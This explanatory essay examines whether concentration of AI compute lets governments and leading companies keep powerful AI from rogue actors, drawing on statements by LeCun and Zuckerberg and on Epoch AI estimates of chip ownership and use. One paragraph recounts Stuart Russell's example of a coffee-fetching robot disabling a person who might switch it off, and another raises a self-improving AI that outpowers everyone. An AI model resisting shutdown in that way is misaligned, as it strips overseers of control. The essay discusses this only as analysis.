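# Compute concentration and whether governments can keep the most powerful AI out of rogue hands

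## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The most powerful AI systems take very large amounts of computing power to build and run, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, control most of it. Some people find this reassuring. They argue that the best-equipped companies and governments will always have better AI than terrorists, criminals and rogue states, and so can spot misuse and defeat whatever they miss. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in writing in July 2024 and again in August 2026. Yann LeCun made a looser version of it while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and American officials have based part of their AI diplomacy with China on a similar argument.

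The argument bundles together claims about chips, software, law and conflict, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

### Compute, weights and rogue actors

"Compute" is the usual word for the computing power that goes into AI. It comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers, and developers use it for training and inference. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model performs well. In inference, the finished model answers requests or carries out tasks. With more compute, developers can train a better model or get more work out of an existing one, by running more copies at once or doing more computation on each problem.

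Chips differ in speed, so the research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only peak speed, not memory, networking or how heavily the chips are used.

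Using compute is also different from owning it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that leading developers use, which Epoch counts separately from what they own. A developer can rent its chips from a hyperscaler, one of the largest data center owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Either company might then be said to hold the compute, the developer because its model is running on the chips and the hyperscaler because it could switch them off. Epoch believes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are the developers with the most compute available in 2025 and 2026, though it says it knows the American industry better than others.

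Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. Most leading American developers keep their models closed, meaning that they keep the weights secret and sell access through websites and programming interfaces. As TIME explained in 2024, this lets them monitor use and bar bad actors. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, as Meta allowed with its Llama series. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", but critics dispute the label because Llama came with restrictions on use. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 from companies that support open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

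"Rogue actor" is the vaguest term in the argument. It can mean a terrorist group, a criminal, a hostile state, or an insider at an AI company, and people who make the argument often have only one of these in mind. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, speaks of "nonstate actors". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more concerned about states. In a position published through Anthropic in July 2026, he ranks authoritarian governments, above all China's, as his primary concern and misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks second. An argument that relies on superior resources applies fairly well to a gang with a few hundred chips. It applies much less well to a state with its own chip industry and leading AI laboratories, and hardly at all to an insider who already works within reach of an AI company's large computers.

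### The seven premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A few companies in a few countries hold most of the compute.
2. More compute gives stronger AI.
3. The lead lasts: others take long enough to catch up for the lead to be of use.
4. Those who hold the compute can see misuse and cut it off.
5. Governments can act through those companies.
6. Stronger AI beats weaker AI in defense.
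7. Those who hold the compute are not themselves rogue.

The conclusion is that governments and the companies can keep the most powerful AI away from rogue actors, and can contain whatever rogue actors do with weaker AI.

Every version of the argument needs premises 1, 2 and 7. If many actors held similar amounts of compute, none would have an advantage (premise 1), and if compute did not make its holders stronger, having more of it would be useless (premise 2). Premise 7 is easier to overlook. Whatever makes the best-resourced side win does so regardless of its aims, so if the holders of the compute are dangerous, the truth of the other premises makes matters worse.

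Keeping powerful AI away from rogue actors requires a lasting lead (premise 3) and some way to detect and stop misuse (premise 4). Containing rogue actors who already have capable AI requires premise 6, and even successful surveillance can't substitute for it once the weights are on someone else's machine. Governments need premise 5 in both cases unless they own the computers themselves.

The argument also requires defenders to stay ahead at all times. LeCun wants the bad guys to "always trail behind", and Zuckerberg writes that defenders must always have the greater balance of power and resources. For ordinary fraud, it would be enough for defenders to be ahead most of the time. But a defense that works nineteen times in twenty is not very reassuring against an attack that could kill very large numbers of people, so the premises have to meet a higher standard in that case.

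### What LeCun and Zuckerberg said

An early form of the argument was about a dangerous machine, not criminals. In October 2019 LeCun was debating the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who held that even a robot built only to fetch coffee would have reason to disable a person who might switch it off. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) lists LeCun's five replies. In the last, he claimed that a second machine, designed only to neutralize the dangerous one, would win every time given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones. The defender's advantage in this version comes from specialization rather than from having more compute.

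The best-known statement of the argument comes from an interview LeCun gave on 26 January 2024, which TIME published the following month. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, asked about the danger of giving powerful tools to people who would misuse them. LeCun first dismissed the worry for the models of the day, citing a RAND study which, by his account, found that they did not make it easier to devise recipes for bioweapons. He allowed that future systems were "a different story". He saw a choice between keeping that technology secret and opening it as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and bad actors would stay behind. He favored opening it, "and then it's my good AI against your bad AI", he said.

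Perrigo returned to the point and asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. LeCun gave the same answer, and added that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, just as societies have police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that American police have a legal monopoly on force, yet many Americans own extremely powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. Perrigo later singled out the exchange in his newsletter. It is revealing because LeCun, in making the comparison with guns, concedes that there is a great deal of violence even when the law has superior force.

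LeCun's reasoning also has a gap. If a company publishes its best weights, the bad guys can have them the same day, so they can lag only in something other than the model. LeCun's answer was the pace of progress, but everyone gets the advances in a published model at the same time.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter defending open release, alongside a new generation of Llama models. He thought open models were safer with respect to unintentional harm because more people can examine them. On deliberate misuse, TIME reported, he argued that large actors could use their own AI to police less sophisticated ones. So long as everyone has access to similar generations of models, he wrote, governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied that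 not all large actors are benevolent, and Andrea Miotti of the advocacy group Control AI replied that an attacker needs to get lucky only once.

Zuckerberg's claim depends on everyone having similar models. He preferred this to secrecy because, he wrote, China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing their model weights. He argued that closed models would therefore leave the leading ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups and universities went without. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg had admitted the technology was easy to steal and proposed to give it away.

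His enthusiasm for open release cooled for a while, and in July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced. On 10 August 2026, he restated the argument at length in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He reasons that a free society lets people have tools that can do harm, but gives its police and military more weapons and more intelligence-gathering. With AI, he argues, defenders will have more compute with which "to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models", and in some cases more advanced models too.

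That last clause is new, and Zuckerberg offers proposals to go with it. Frontier labs would give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials and lab engineers could find and patch weaknesses in critical systems before the public release. The government might also have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. He expects such periods to be short, since he describes even a two-month lead over competitors as incredibly valuable and warns that the country could lose its position if American releases are delayed by a month. He is less confident about biology, where he sees few precedents. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear.

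The essay also raises a problem for its own thesis. Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI that concentrated on efficiency could get a hundred times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of power. It might then be more powerful than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. If so, comparing chip counts would no longer show who is stronger, and premise 2 would fail in the form he needs. He proposes that Meta and other companies build so much compute that they can keep up in self-improvement and still devote most of their capacity to people's own goals.

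### Shared models or held-back models

By 2026, Zuckerberg was combining two different arguments. One is that everyone has much the same models and defenders win because they run them on more compute. The other is that defenders have models most people cannot get.

The shared-models version of the argument is mostly about inference. Suppose a defender can spare 100,000 H100e and an attacker has 100. With identical weights, the defender can run a thousand copies of the model for every one the attacker runs, or use a thousand times as much computation to check each piece of code. How much this protects the defender depends on the kind of attack. A cloud company can spare only some of its chips, because most are busy serving customers, and a hospital under attack has only the AI that it can afford or that someone lends it. Concentrated compute therefore helps the hospital only if someone makes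 that compute available to defend it.

Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt described this future in a 2024 interview with the magazine Noema, quoted by Data Center Dynamics. He suspects that the US and China will each have a few extremely powerful computers capable of invention on their own. Their abilities would exceed what either country would give to competitors, or to its own citizens without permission, and they would be kept on army bases behind barbed wire. Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes keeping AI chips and weights from rogue actors much as states guard fissile material.

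Officials have used milder language for a similar aim. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Bessent said that the two "AI superpowers" would discuss best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by Semafor. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent also called it of the utmost importance for the US to keep its lead over China. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to hold a dialogue on 19 May, according to Brookings. The reasoning, according to a separate Brookings analysis, is that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of top models and the two countries have the most powerful clusters of chips, so their governments have a unique capacity, and responsibility, to limit misuse by others. This argument favours working with China as a rival that holds compute, whereas Amodei treats the Chinese government as the main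 danger.

The two versions draw on the seven premises in different ways.

| Premise | Shared models, more compute for defenders | Strongest models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Few hold the compute | Needed: defenders must have far more than attackers | Needed: few enough holders to control |
| 2. Compute gives strength | Needed for inference | Needed mainly for training |
| 3. The lead lasts | The lead in chips must last | The lead in models must last |
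| 4. Holders see misuse | Mostly unavailable once people run the weights themselves | Needed wherever outsiders have access |
| 5. Governments can act through holders | Needed for public defense; companies can defend themselves without it | Needed, unless the government owns the computers |
| 6. Stronger AI wins in defense | Needed from the day of release | Needed once others catch up |
| 7. Holders are not rogue | Needed | Needed, with fewer outsiders able to check them |

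The shared-models version is most vulnerable at premise 6, because attackers get a capable model on the first day and the defense has to work at once. Holding models back only delays the day the defense has to work, unless the lead never closes. Meanwhile, whoever decides on access has a great deal of power, which is why Zuckerberg objects to any single, centralized superintelligence.

The versions differ widely in practice on premise 4. A developer that serves a closed model can read requests and close accounts, but it can do neither when a user runs downloaded weights on private hardware. In his essay, Zuckerberg goes further by promising a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. He also wants laboratories to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems. Meta could not see harmful use of the private mode, so in that case the argument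 has to rest on the defenders' greater compute.

The two versions of the argument lead to opposite policies on open release. If safety comes from defenders running common models on more chips, restricting release keeps needed tools from the many people who maintain ordinary systems, and governments should leave open weights alone or encourage them. If safety comes from a lead in models, each open release at the frontier gives away both that lead and the ability to monitor use, and governments should prevent it or at least delay it. Evidence for one policy often does not support the other. For instance, proof that closed developers catch most misuse would not show that open models are safe.

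The US government briefly tried the held-back policy in June 2026. On 12 June it imposed an export control directive aimed at non-US nationals on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the directive less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The open-weights letter followed in July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI in the opposite camp two days before the letter appeared. The signatories make a more modest claim than Zuckerberg's. They write that defenders need models with capabilities "comparable" to those of attackers, but parity alone doesn't ensure that defenders will win. Zuckerberg's conclusion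 also depends on defenders having more compute than attackers.

Willison (2026) points out in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei's reply of 27 July does not fully match either version of the argument. He opposes a ban on open weights and agrees that they strengthen competition, but he doubts that broad access favors defenders, especially in biology, where a model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense takes years. He would keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two measures protect a national lead, and under the third, open release would be decided model by model.

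Developers on both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. Those that sell access to closed models gain from suspicion of open ones, as Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024, and Meta gains when others build on its models. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman sees a deeper problem with Meta's position. In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) argues that giving everyone models will not spread power while a few companies own the machines and decide who may use them. The shared-models version of the argument cannot easily give up this concentration of compute. Zuckerberg wants superintelligence spread as widely as possible, but his answer to misuse depends on the defenders keeping more compute than everyone they might have to stop.

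Meta treated two of its models differently on the day of the essay. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that the company announced the open release of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer, and promised developers a way to access the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

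## How concentrated is frontier compute?

The first premise of the argument is that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the compute. Whether this is true depends on what counts as holding it. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 276,000 H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, SpaceX's AI business owns the chips, and Anthropic uses all of them under an agreement of May 2026. The site therefore adds to SpaceX's total if compute is counted by owner, to Anthropic's if it is counted by user, and to that of the United States if it is counted by country.

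The degree of concentration depends on whether one compares owners, developers or countries. Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. The five AI developers with the most compute, only two of which belong to those companies, probably used around 38% of the world total at the end of 2025. The United States has several times as much compute as China, though the exact multiple depends partly on the unit of measurement.

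### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google has by far the largest share. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google owns around a quarter of the world total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents, and Meta about 10%. That leaves a little over a third of the world total for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

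Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates their purchases from sellers' data. Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI compute, regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among the companies using outside analysts' estimates. For instance, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

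Epoch then compares the result with each company's capital spending, the money it spent on buildings and equipment. In the analysts' figures for 2024, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which seems unlikely because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

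Google and Amazon also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium, and Epoch credits all of these chips to their designers. The five hyperscalers accounted for only a little over 55% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, so the chips they design themselves are the main reason their share of all compute reaches 71%.

The estimates have several weaknesses. Epoch had only one analyst's figure for Oracle's purchases in 2024 and extrapolated the buyers of AMD's chips from estimates for that same year. It leaves out chips smuggled into China and can't fully break down a large remainder labeled "Other". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also explains that ownership can be unclear. Outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, for example, but Epoch assigns shared sites like this to the technology company. Still, about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end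 of 2025, so the five companies' true share would be below half only if Epoch had overcounted their chips by more than four million H100e, which seems unlikely.

It is less clear that the share will keep rising. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that its five largest customers made up slightly over 50% of data center revenue and that other customers were leading its growth. Earlier in 2025, four of those five, excluding Meta, had already made up about 50%. Anthropic also planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, and Epoch AI, which credits all TPUs to Google, says it will revisit that practice.

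The other 29%, about 5.8 million H100e, belongs to SpaceX, Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many others. That is nearly as much as the five leading developers were using combined. Even a thousandth of the world total would be 20,000 H100e. The hyperscalers' share is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a small but determined group could get by buying chips or renting them from a hyperscaler.

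### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and, since 2026, SpaceX. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but don't give all of them to their AI laboratories. Both companies also use chips to run large models that choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see, and Google rents much of its capacity to customers.

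Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025. They cover research, training and inference. Each 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true figure, according to Epoch's model.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Median as a share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
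| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI's figure rests on the best evidence, because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computing capacity draws: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI bought roughly the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold overall. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips, one needing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000. Epoch would assign 60 megawatts to the 1,500-watt chip and 40 to the other, giving 40,000 of each. It would then convert both into H100e.

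The result depends on what OpenAI meant by its power figures. Epoch gives a 90% chance that they cover only the computing equipment and a 10% chance that they include cooling and other overhead, in which case OpenAI would have had fewer chips. A separate calculation divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. It gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. The two methods agree less well for 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

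Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo to investors by its competitor OpenAI, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, $6.8 billion, was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its many Google and Amazon chips may have been cheaper to rent. Some physical evidence also supports the 1.4-gigawatt figure. Epoch estimates that Amazon had installed about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at a campus in Indiana, and Anthropic was renting large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

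The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google has said about half its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, but part of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Meta's chips were split about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates, but Meta then shifted its priorities toward frontier AI. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied sites in Memphis.

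Epoch's count slightly overstates Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's because it treats similar arrangements inconsistently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch counts that compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, but Epoch leaves out those chips because OpenAI did not pay for them. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

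The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world total depends on how many chips were running at the end of 2025, which nobody has counted. About 20 million H100e had been sold by then, but a chip can take weeks or months after its sale is recorded to start running in a data center. Josh You's reference case assumes a delay of one quarter, which gives 16 million H100e in operation. Assuming a delay of two quarters lowers the estimate to about 12 million.

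So the five developers used 31% of the world's AI compute if all 20 million H100e were running, 38% if 16 million were, and 51% if 12 million were. The 51% figure is right only if the installation delay was half a year, which looks rather long. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks, though other buyers may be slower and some chips spend time with server manufacturers first. The figures for the developers could also be off. If all five were at the bottom of their intervals, they would together have 27% of the 16 million, and if all five were at the top, they would have 55%. Both are unlikely because they would require five errors in the same direction.

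So five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but the five leading developers probably don't use most of it. The rest goes to less prominent makers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for video, biology and robotics. The leading developers' records would cover only around two-fifths of AI compute, so a government that wanted to monitor most of it would do better to seek records from the owners.

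### How far the leaders' share could grow

OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of the world's AI compute have been growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from about 103,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's computing power was probably growing even faster than OpenAI's.

Josh You works out where this would lead. Suppose that two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and that theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so after *t* years it is

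share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Josh You rounds to a doubling and about 80%. The formula passes 100% within another year, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then. If all five leading developers grew at this pace, their combined share would rise from 38% to 80% in a little over two and a half years, around the middle of 2028. But the evidence for such growth comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows enough about their laboratories to say how quickly those laboratories' compute is growing.

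Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of scenarios about Europe's place in AI, estimates that the world's AI data center capacity, measured in gigawatts, is growing about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the last two years. At those rates, its share of the world's AI power capacity would be growing by about 36% a year, close to Josh You's estimate of a third, which uses different units.

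Josh You calls the calculation a naïve illustration, and it could fail in several ways. The leaders can take a bigger share only while someone else has compute to give up. Much of the remaining capacity is committed under long contracts, and Google and Meta earn too much from recommendation systems to easily give up the chips that run them. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May, when Josh You attributed the rise to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

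Once the leaders have most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the world makes more chips. In 2026, companies were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, which already took most of the operating profits of the largest data center owners. Josh You estimates that for the leaders to keep quadrupling their compute once they have most of the total, overall spending would have to more than double each year, even allowing for better chips. That would require AI to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Europe 2031 instead projects that growth in capacity will slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because there are too few of the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. The leaders' growth would then have to slow too, though they could still end up with a very large share of the world's compute.

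Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most usable AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI compute belongs to just two companies"). He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so the two companies' half of the additions would far outperform all the older chips.

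This reasoning overlooks the half of the new compute that goes to other companies. If two companies hold less than half of the old compute and exactly half of the new, they hold less than half overall, however good the new chips are. Patel's conclusion is right only if they take more than half of the capacity added in 2028, though it needn't be much more. For example, if they held 35% of an existing 110 gigawatts, and the 70 gigawatts added in 2028 did four times as much work per watt, taking 56% of the new capacity would give them a majority.

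It is uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic can reach half of the compute added in 2027, which would be 25 gigawatts. Josh You cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 and outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts, it would add only six or seven during 2027, and Anthropic would have to add around 18 for the pair to reach 25. Patel's forecast is more plausible if the two companies reach half only toward the end of the year. By Josh You's formula, the pair would hold 47% at the end of 2028 if they held 20% at the end of 2025. The two projections are closer than they first appear, but neither shows that the growth will continue.

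The leaders can also rent compute from each other, and Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the clearest case so far. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or $15 billion a year, which is more than twice its reported cloud bill for 2025. The deal includes Colossus 1, whose total capacity equals 23% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and 45% of what SpaceXAI was using. From June 2026, Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer and much larger site in the same area. Google also rents from SpaceX.

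Deals like this can change the ranking of developers in a few weeks, even if no one builds new capacity. They don't change ownership figures, and when one of the five developers rents from another, the five's combined share stays the same. According to the SpaceX filing that Bloomberg cites, either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose a substantial part of its compute within three months. A developer renting on these terms has less secure access to the compute than its owner does.

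In April 2026, Anthropic arranged with Amazon and Google to expand its computing capacity by several gigawatts. OpenAI had added Amazon as a supplier in February. It also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These commitments probably raised the two companies' share during 2026, but the size of the increase depends on how quickly the capacity came online.

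### Which countries they are in

Epoch's ownership figures don't show where compute is located, because a company headquartered in one country may build in another. The best available figure for location is somewhat old. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It also expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2% of the country's GDP.

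The five largest AI data centers are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI. In order of size, they are Colossus 2; the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses; Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic; Meta's Prometheus; and a Microsoft site in Atlanta. Each has between about 770,000 and 1.5 million H100e. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch's data insight *Largest AI Data Center* covers only 26% of the world's AI capacity as of March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e, so it can't be used to work out national shares.

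Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's compute at around 5% in H100 equivalents (H100e) but 11.5% in gigawatts. The figures differ because Chinese chips do less computing for the same electricity. H100e is the better unit for estimating how much AI a country can train or run. The 5% figure may be too low, since Epoch's data leave out smuggled chips, and Chinese firms can also rent compute abroad.

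Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the size of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They left out one group of buildings because it had so little cooling that it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. They then looked for signs that the remaining buildings were running, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored ghost images of fan blades, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes its picture.

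Three buildings appeared to be in operation. From Huawei's sales when each one opened, Cottier and Bye inferred that they held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. They searched Chinese data centers and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, which puts the Chinese site at about 7% of Colossus 2. That ratio implies roughly 1.15 million H100e for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites gave it 1,475,000, which would put Horinger at 5.5%, but Horinger is far smaller on either figure. The gap looks unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100e for the site in early 2028, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million once SpaceX completes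 its plans.

The two sites also explain most of the gap between China's 5% share in H100e and its 11.5% share in gigawatts. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, while Colossus 2 provides nearly 1,200, based on the figures in Epoch's list. The Chinese site therefore does about 40% as much computing for the same power, which is close to the 43% ratio between China's two shares.

Limited chip production and smaller budgets hold China back further. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by each chip's performance and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years,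 while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Other countries have small shares for now, but some have large plans. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's compute. Its default forecast for 2031, measured in gigawatts, is a bit less than 70% for the United States, 15% for China, slightly above 5% for Europe and about 11% for everyone else. The last group includes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, where developers have announced sites of a gigawatt or more. If the forecast is right, compute will still be mostly American in 2031, but more governments will have a large data center within their borders.

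Estimates of the overall American compute lead over China vary. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. Dividing Carnegie's three-quarters share for the United States by China's share gives fifteen to one using China's 5% in H100 equivalents, or between six and seven to one using its 11.5% in gigawatts. Both calculations mix location with ownership and combine figures from different years. Nine to one is a reasonable middle estimate.

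A single developer can use only part of its country's compute. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If this ratio and his national one are both right, the Chinese laboratory's share of its country's compute must be about two and a half times the American laboratory's share of its own.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that what counts is how much compute a country concentrates in a single project. On that view, China could catch up, or even take the lead, by pooling its chips while American companies continued to compete with one another. On the newer figures, pooling would help China less than this suggests. China's 5% share of 20 million H100e is one million. If the Chinese government could put all of it into one project, that project would have had about as much compute as Meta's laboratory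 at the end of 2025, and less than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

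## Does more compute produce stronger AI?

Having most of the world's chips helps against rogue actors only if the holders can turn those chips into better AI. They generally can, because models trained with more compute predict text better and score higher on tests. But the argument also requires that the actor with the most compute has the strongest model, and that it keeps its advantage as training gets cheaper for everyone else.

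### From money to capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express the relationship in a short formula. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware converts the money into a number of computing operations, and the training method converts the operations into performance, *p*:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h depends on the price of chips and f_a on the quality of the algorithms. Performance is measured directly, for example by a model's error rate on a test. A capability is something the model can do in the world, like writing working software. Pilz and colleagues assume that a capability appears once performance passes a certain level.

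The number of operations AI chips could perform per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, thanks to better algorithms. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

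Each dollar now buys more performance, so the investment *i* needed to reach a given level of performance falls, and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also achieves a higher performance *p*, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same improvement, so cheaper training that helps a small developer normally helps the largest one too.

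This is also why the largest investor finds new capabilities first. At any given time, performance rises with spending, so whoever spends the most has the highest *p*. As chips and algorithms improve, everyone's *p* rises, and the biggest spender is the first to reach the level at which a new capability appears, followed by the others in order of budget. The same holds for dangerous capabilities, so the first developer with a model good at, say, breaking into computers will probably be a large company rather than a criminal group.

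The conclusion depends on three simplifying assumptions that Pilz and colleagues initially make: budgets stay constant, everyone has the same chips and algorithms at the same prices, and actors can use only models they trained themselves. The last assumption fails whenever someone publishes or steals a model's weights, because a follower then needs no training budget.

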